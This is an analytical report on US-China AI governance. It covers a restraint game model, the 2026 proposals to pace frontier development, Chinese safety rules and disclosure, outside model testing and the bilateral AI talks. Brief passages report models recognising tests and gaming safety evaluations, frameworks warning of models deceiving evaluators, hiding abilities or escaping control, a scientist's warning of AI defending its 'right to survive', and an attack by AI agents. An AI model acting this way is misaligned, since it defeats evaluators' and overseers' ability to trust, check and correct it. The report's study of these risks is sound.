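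Beijing's own objection is that safety talk may be a way of holding China back. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), though he also warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political and ideological security. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's proposals for a pause as part of a "safety narrative" that the company has built over years.

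American advocates can answer that restraint would bind their own laboratories too. But many of them also ask for tighter limits on China in the same document, so the suspicion has some basis. According to Lee, Beijing would ask: if Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### A two-player game

A simple game shows when talk can change a government's choice. Two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below give the value of each outcome to the government that is choosing.

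| Own choice | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose that a government values restraint at 4 if the other side also restrains and 0 if it does not, and racing at 3 if the other side restrains and 2 if it does not. If it thinks the other side will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. Talks that raised the government's estimate from 60 to 70 per cent would therefore change its decision.

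Fortune argues that the AI rivalry resembles a stag hunt more than a race. In game theory, a stag hunt is a situation in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone, and neither wants to wait for the stag if the other has gone after rabbits. In Fortune's comparison, the stag includes preventing dangerous mistakes.

Even here, a government has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do, because if it races, it gets 3 when the other government shows restraint and only 2 when both race. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A promise should raise trust only if a government that meant to break it would find it damaging or difficult to make, so an embarrassing account of one's own accident may be more convincing than a statement of good intentions.

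If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner expects a lasting military or economic advantage, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* at every level of trust. Even a government certain of the other's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players race although both would prefer mutual restraint. An article in China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, describes AI governance as a prisoner's dilemma and blames the Trump administration for putting American interests ahead of regulation.

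Inspection can restore the first game. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and being caught cuts the cheat's payoff to 1, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*. Restraint is then the better choice when trust, *p*, is above 2/(1 + 4*q*). When *q* is 0.5, racing alone is worth 3 and the required trust is 2/3. When *q* is 0.75, the required trust falls to 1/2, so better inspection can make up for some missing trust. When *q* is 0.25 or below, no amount of trust is enough.

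Evidence of danger can also change the payoffs. Suppose no inspection is possible, but both governments become convinced that racing carries a 40 per cent chance of an accident that wipes out the racer's gains. Racing alone is then worth 3 instead of 5, and racing together 1.2 instead of 2. Restraint becomes the better choice once *p* is above about 0.55. A briefing on a real accident could therefore encourage restraint even if it did not make either side trust the other more.

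Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. With these payoffs, restraint is rational in the first game if each state expects the other to restrain, but in the second only if inspection or fear of an accident makes racing less attractive.

The game leaves out a great deal. It treats each country as one player, though a government may be unable to restrain its own companies. It gives both sides the same payoffs, though one is ahead. Real governments choose repeatedly, so a country that discovers cheating can resume its own development, which makes restraint safer unless the cheater gains a decisive lead first. Inspectors can also raise false alarms or learn commercial secrets, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as racing. Most importantly,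 nobody knows the real payoffs, and much of the argument over dialogue is about whether the payoff for racing while the other side holds back is closer to 3 or 5.

### The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

This argument became practical in the late summer of 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

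Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Amodei wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger action against model theft and distillation. In effect, China would accept limits on its own progress while the United States kept working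 to keep it behind.

Beijing responded within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times was blunter and called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a longer passage in which the newspaper accused the United States of seeking "regulatory monopolies" and trying to exclude China from global governance.

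None of this ruled out discussing dangerous models. Guo criticised the proposal's hostility but did not address the idea of slower development. The state television post two weeks earlier, which many observers took as a signal of China's conditions for talks, had mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. It had also demanded that American rules apply equally to American companies. The post was far from an offer to slow down, but it left more room for a narrow agreement than the Global Times editorial did.

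Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual one. Suppose that, in the game, China values mutual restraint at only 2.5 because it would remain behind. Racing while the Americans restrain is still worth 3, so China would race even if it trusted Washington completely. If throttling takes 1 point off each of China's racing payoffs, restraint becomes the better choice once China puts the probability of American restraint above 2/3. But the threat itself could lower China's estimate below that level, or persuade Chinese leaders to spend more on making their own chips.

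Washington gave two different reasons for refusing to slow down. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a claim about *p*, the chance that the other side will hold back. If *p* is close to zero, racing is the right choice even in the first game, but better information or a credible Chinese promise could change that. Trump called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to eclipse the United States, The Korea Times reported. He also said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Taken literally, that is a claim about the payoff from racing while the other side holds back, and it would be a reason to race even if China had agreed to stop.

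The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this view to the belief that the first country to build AI with roughly human abilities will use it to gain a strategic advantage. The belief may be right, but Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that it skips many steps. He asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant. These questions also apply to Amodei, who warns about both losing control of AI and losing the lead. Bauschard still agrees with him that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

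Trump's position may be less fixed than his slogan suggests. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggests that his liking for bilateral deals could lead to cooperation on shared risks while the two countries keep competing. Later in September, he and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel, which is much like the "AI red phone" that the Center for American Progress had listed first among its proposals. They did not agree to any slowdown, and Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If China offered to accept limits subject to inspection, that would answer Bessent's objection but not Trump's, so Washington's response would indicate which matters more. Guo's reply to Amodei contained no such offer.

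## What outsiders can learn about Chinese AI, and what they cannot

How much restraint Washington could expect from Beijing depends partly on facts about Chinese AI, many of which outsiders can learn without talks. The Chinese government publishes its rules for developers. Chinese companies publish papers and many of their best models, which American and British officials have tested. Outsiders know much less about unreleased models, unreported accidents and the Chinese military's use of AI.

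### Binding rules

China's main binding rules on chatbots and similar services date from August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to register its model with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment before launch. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A national standard from April 2025 explains how to test for 31 categories of risk. It is officially optional, but it supplies criteria for the assessment, so a company that ignored it might fail to register.

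Content control takes up much of this system. In a 2024 document that Wasil and Durgin quote, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 told providers to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. The committee also told them to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services without their test results, so outsiders can learn that a chatbot passed but not how well it did. The 2023 rules cover only services for the public, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without registering it.

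Chinese regulators are turning to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials are also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the world's first.

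Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese regulation still deals mainly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. They recommend that regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks, which suggests that no rule clearly required this when they published their paper in June 2026.

### Guidance and voluntary promises

The fullest official account of AI risks is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, a year after version 2.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The law scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that companies do not have to follow the framework, but regulators can use it as a yardstick. He said version 1.0 concentrated on flaws in AI and its applications, 2.0 added effects on jobs and ethics, and 3.0 pays more attention to agents.

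The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and calls for vigilance about whether its development could escape human control. The framework also warns that models might obtain outside resources without permission, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). An appendix recommends managing agents rather like employees. Each would have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, need human approval for risky actions, and lose its credentials when retired.

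OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), which describes that appendix, also notes that the framework lists risks that American documents leave out, such as "cognitive warfare" and threats to ideological security. One clause classes the loss of supplies through foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, which gives Chinese negotiators another argument for bringing up chip controls in safety talks.

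China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260 issued a guide for providers of generative AI, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and advice for each phase from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues find that China has done less to reduce catastrophic risks during model development.

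In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version of the pledge that added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia went further that month with a framework for catastrophic risks. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", at which the developer may have to restrict further work or release. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The two organisations offer the framework as an example for developers and cannot enforce it.

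| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Registration and assessment of public services |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised 2025 | Binding | General provisions on AI risk monitoring and assessment |
| Generative AI security standard, 2025 | Recommended | Tests for 31 categories of risk |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Guidance | Types of risk and ways to reduce them |
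| Emergency response guide, 2025 | Guidance | Preparing for and handling incidents |
| Company safety commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | Testing before and after release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Warning lines for catastrophic risks |

Chinese institutions also run their own risk tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code. The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its framework to Chinese and foreign models in July 2025 and reported that none had crossed a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

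### What companies disclose

Chinese companies publish little about the safety of particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found safety results for 31, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of those 31 releases had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis counted figures or substantive findings on matters such as harmful answers, evasion of safeguards and dangerous abilities, but not general statements that a company had tested its model.

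The method makes the share look small, because SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's results towards its other versions. A company that published thorough tests of one model and then released nine smaller versions would score only 10 per cent. SemiAnalysis also warned that the lack of a published result does not prove that no test was run, Arab48 reports. DeepSeek, for example, says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but has not published the results.

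SemiAnalysis's figure has no Western equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish a long report with each major model, including tests of whether it could help with hacking or biological weapons. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. By contrast, the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards when it released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes. (CAISI is the US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

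But Western disclosure is uneven. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety documentation, and xAI launched Grok 4 without any. The leading American companies disclose more than their Chinese rivals, though they may not test more. Chinese developers often publish the model itself, which lets outsiders run the missing tests.

### Tests of downloadable models

CAISI did not need Z.ai's help to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers.

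CAISI compares models by giving each one an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. A model's chance of succeeding at a task is modelled as 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>), which is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability increases. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then compares a Chinese model's ability with that of earlier American models.

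CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, with nine sets of tests in five fields. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. So on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. DeepSeek's model was roughly equal to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

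DeepSeek's own report had suggested a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results. It belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China, so a second government's findings are a useful check.

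Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Its main finding was that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones that a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

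| Model | Test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 months |

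The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than an American model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. UK AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. They have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The comparison may also make the Chinese models look better than they are, because both matched American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen.

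The next Chinese model narrowed part of that gap. The two institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July, before Moonshot had published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. But in 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best American models achieved in 20 tasks on average.

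Safeguards are a clearer weakness. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. But none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, and CAISI rated it probably better than other open-weight models in this respect. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway. Chinese developers reply that openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models proved less useful.

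Outside testing also becomes less reliable if a model behaves differently during a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A joint report by US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour and security. Downloading a model's weights does not solve this, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from them.

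### How large the gap is

Estimates of the overall gap depend on how and when it is measured. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A percentage gap can look small when a test includes many tasks that both sides' models can solve, as CAISI's science questions show. A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it changes whenever either side releases a strong model. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

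The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated a lag of 3 to 12 months. Its report appears in Chinese as Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). In their introduction, the Chinese editors call it a product of "confrontational" thinking and argue that American hawks use such warnings to lobby for suppressing Chinese AI. The report does recommend action against the spread of Chinese models, but this does not make its measurements wrong. The lag that CAISI found for GLM-5.2 falls within its range.

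The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu is said to have delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips, and that American developers have made distillation harder. It suggests that the lag, which it puts at three to six months, could grow to about nine. That is a forecast made less than two weeks after the November chip rule. The research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is a reasonable working figure. With a lag of that length, Chinese leaders could fear falling behind for good, but Washington cannot assume that a danger in today's American models will stay out of Chinese ones for long.

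### Experts' statements and visits

Outsiders can get some idea of what Chinese experts fear from Wasil and Durgin's 2024 survey of public statements, but not from test scores. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared every technology to nuclear technology and said it might be best not to discover dangerous materials such as uranium. Fang Binxing, a prominent computer scientist, warned of AI systems that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". The survey is now mainly useful as history, because it predates DeepSeek's rise and comes from a time when China had no counterpart to the Western safety institutes.

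Chinese officials have since used similar language. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said governments should strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Such remarks make it safer for other Chinese officials to raise the subject, but they do not commit Beijing to spending money or delaying a model.

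Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives this some support. A Chinese scientist and a Cambridge researcher led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and other companies. The paper ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing dangers. It puts loss of control in a separate category of catastrophic risks, whose causes it describes as poorly understood, but still recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release.

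Concordia, which works in Chinese and English, publishes English reports on the state of AI safety in China. Visitors to China can ask questions that published reports leave open, such as how many people at a company work on safety and who can delay a launch. Foreigners can also meet Chinese developers at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. But hosts choose what visitors see, China's secrecy laws discourage engineers from saying much, and foreigners tend to meet the Chinese experts who are most interested in talking to them.

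### Racing or spreading

Analysts disagree about what China's leaders want from AI. Some think the leaders are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Others think they mainly want factories, hospitals and government offices to use existing AI.

The case that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) starts with statements by Chinese leaders and companies. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was aiming beyond AGI at superintelligence. The government also spends heavily on domestic chips, which a race would require. But these executives do not speak for the Party, and the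 chips could also be meant for other uses, such as in factories and hospitals.

The argument that China is focused on spreading AI through its economy is based on the government's stated goals. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but set no date for AGI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to emphasise practical applications. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern, and are encouraging its use across the economy while preparing for a loss of control.

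China's tolerance of open-weight models also fits this view better. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the others would have a strong reason to keep its best models secret. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the publication of weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If that is right, Beijing is competing hard for users and influence rather than to be first to AGI.

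The public evidence therefore suggests that the government mainly aims to spread the use of AI, while some leading Chinese companies race to build more capable systems. But the government may emphasise applications partly because it lacks the chips to race, and its aims could change if it had them. It would also be unlikely to announce a secret national project, though outsiders might notice signs of one, such as an order to leading laboratories to stop publishing model weights or to pool their chips.

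If Chinese leaders mainly want economic growth, they have less to gain from racing while the United States holds back in the game described in the previous section, and their promise of restraint is easier to believe. But they may still do little to restrain Chinese companies that are racing.

### What talks might reveal

Foreign testers see only the models that Chinese companies release, and do not know what the companies hold back or why. If Zhipu delays a model, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company lacks chips, found a safety problem or is waiting for a better time to launch. Measurements of how far Chinese models lag behind also compare only released models, so the gap between the laboratories' best internal systems could be larger or smaller. In talks, Chinese regulators could explain which test results would make them stop a release and whether they ever examine internal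 models. They might not have an answer, since the registration rules do not require companies to show them internal models.

Accidents are harder still to study from outside. Hugging Face and OpenAI both publicly described the July attack, but a Chinese laboratory that had a similar accident on its own network might tell only a ministry, or nobody. The problem extends beyond China. World Internet Conference researchers found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Officials could exchange accounts of accidents without naming the companies, so that each side could compare them with its own record.

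Military use is the largest gap in public knowledge. The Center for a New American Security judges that Chinese models are good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy needs and slow responses have limited their deployment. Procurement notices show what systems the Chinese military wants to buy, but not whether they work or which decisions officers leave to them. The World Internet Conference study leaves out military AI, and the House committees put some of their evidence in a classified annex. Chinese and Western militaries are unlikely to describe their targeting software to each other. They could still say which kinds of decisions always need a person's approval, although the other side could not verify this.

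China's emergency plans set out what officials should do in a crisis, but foreigners cannot tell from them what would happen in the first few hours. A company might hide the problem from its ministry, and the ministry might need permission from the Party leadership before warning another government. A joint exercise based on a fictional incident could expose some of these delays, including ones the Chinese officials taking part had not expected.

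## Official talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese leaders announced government talks on AI in November 2023, May 2026 and September 2026. In those three years, the two governments are publicly known to have held only one meeting entirely about AI, in Geneva in 2024, and one mainly about it, in New York in September 2026. Their understandings about AI and weapons came from leaders' summits instead.

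### Geneva, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met outside San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems. Days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government announced such a promise. The AI talks were part of a wider effort to repair relations, in which the presidents also agreed to reopen the military contacts that Beijing had cut off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

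Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with two Americans, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the Party's foreign affairs office. The other Americans came from the State and Commerce Departments and the National Security Council. Most of the Chinese bodies that write rules for AI developers therefore attended, which was apparently not the case at the Shenzhen summit two years later. Neither delegation list includes a defence ministry.

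Each side described the risks it saw and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegation asked for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over those restrictions and were not seeking joint research. Afterwards they said they had raised China's misuse of AI.

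The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round. Neither government had gone to Geneva to sign anything, so the meeting was not quite a failure, but each side used part of it to complain about something the other refused to discuss. Biden left office in January 2025 without holding another round.

### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also called for care in developing military AI. An official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report. The statement's main strength is that the two published accounts agree, so neither government can easily deny having made it.

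Washington had spent months pressing Beijing to talk about nuclear weapons, with little success. The Pentagon had estimated a year earlier that China had about 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Lima statement avoided that dispute because it did not require China to count, limit or show its weapons. Both presidents also gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without him. Each therefore has a reason to keep the promise even if nobody checks.

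The statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the information behind it. If warning software misread satellite data and reported 40 incoming missiles, a president who ordered a launch in response would still be complying with the statement. American policy already went further. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human involved in the president's decision and in all actions critical to "informing and executing" it. Biden and Xi could have jointly adopted that wording, which would have covered at least part of the warning system.

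The omission may matter more over time. BusinessLIVE notes that the Pentagon expected China to keep many more of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030. Commanders could fire such weapons before an attack arrives, but with only minutes to choose, they will depend more on automatic warning. Neither government said that officials would follow up the statement, and BusinessLIVE reports that the Geneva talks are not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions.

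### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than a year. Specialists interviewed in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, by Stanford University's DigiChina project, credit Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company released to a limited group in the spring of 2026, with bringing the subject back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials first treated the model's hacking ability as American hype, or as a pretext for denying the model to China, but later began to worry that American companies would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. If she is right, Beijing had its own reason to want talks, because it could use them to find out what the new American models could do and to agree on some rules for cyberattacks.

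Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' main readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), lists trade, health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement as fields for more cooperation and does not mention AI. Five days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said this. Researchers at Fudan University thought that the summit had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework". But Guo gave no date, agenda or names in the remarks The Standard reports, and the two presidents had in effect agreed to restart what Biden and Xi began in 2023.

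They also gave their officials a deadline, Xi's autumn visit to Washington, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). By July, the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were set to top the agenda, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They also predicted that American controls would tighten anyway. The November chip rule confirmed that prediction but does not show that they were right about Washington's motive.

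Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic policy, in New York on the weekend before the September summit. American officials said the two men mainly discussed AI. Bessent told reporters on Monday 21 September that he had proposed a way for each government to notify the other and that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The two sides had settled on the name "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and agreed to meet again. He Lifeng's requests are not public.

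Three days later Trump seemed to rule out anything more ambitious. Before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). Xi then named AI first among the subjects for the two countries and said they had a responsibility to keep it "always under human control". Their positions were closer than they sounded, because Xi's public remarks did not propose a limit on development or any joint rule, and each government could try to keep AI under control separately.

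The summit produced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for warning of incidents. The dialogue's next meeting is due by November. The White House published these terms late on 25 September. By then it was calling the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text kept the name Bessent had announced on Monday. The difference would matter if a later American official argued that the dialogue covers only machines more capable than people.

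Neither text limited what developers could train or release. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. CBS News reports that the two governments separately agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. That work may be a better setting for discussing weapons than a dialogue led by finance officials.

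### The November exchange and Shenzhen

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. It remains unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent's account in Sputnik describes what the two sides expect to discuss, such as tests of advanced models before release, but does not mention an earlier session on these topics.

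China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, a forum on tariffs that Trump and Xi also set up in 2026, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Officials could have publicised an AI session in the same way, but reports of the Shenzhen trip do not mention one. The likeliest explanation is that the leaders' meeting took the place of an AI session, though officials may have met privately. The White House had said in September that the Board of Trade was already operating, seven weeks before the board's first meeting. It may also have announced the AI dialogue before any talks had taken place.

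It is also unclear who will lead the dialogue. Bessent speaks for the American side, and He Lifeng was his counterpart in New York and attended the Beijing summit in May, so it is reasonable to treat them as the political heads. Neither government appears to have named the officials who would run the sessions. Outsiders would know more about what the dialogue can do if they knew who those officials were.

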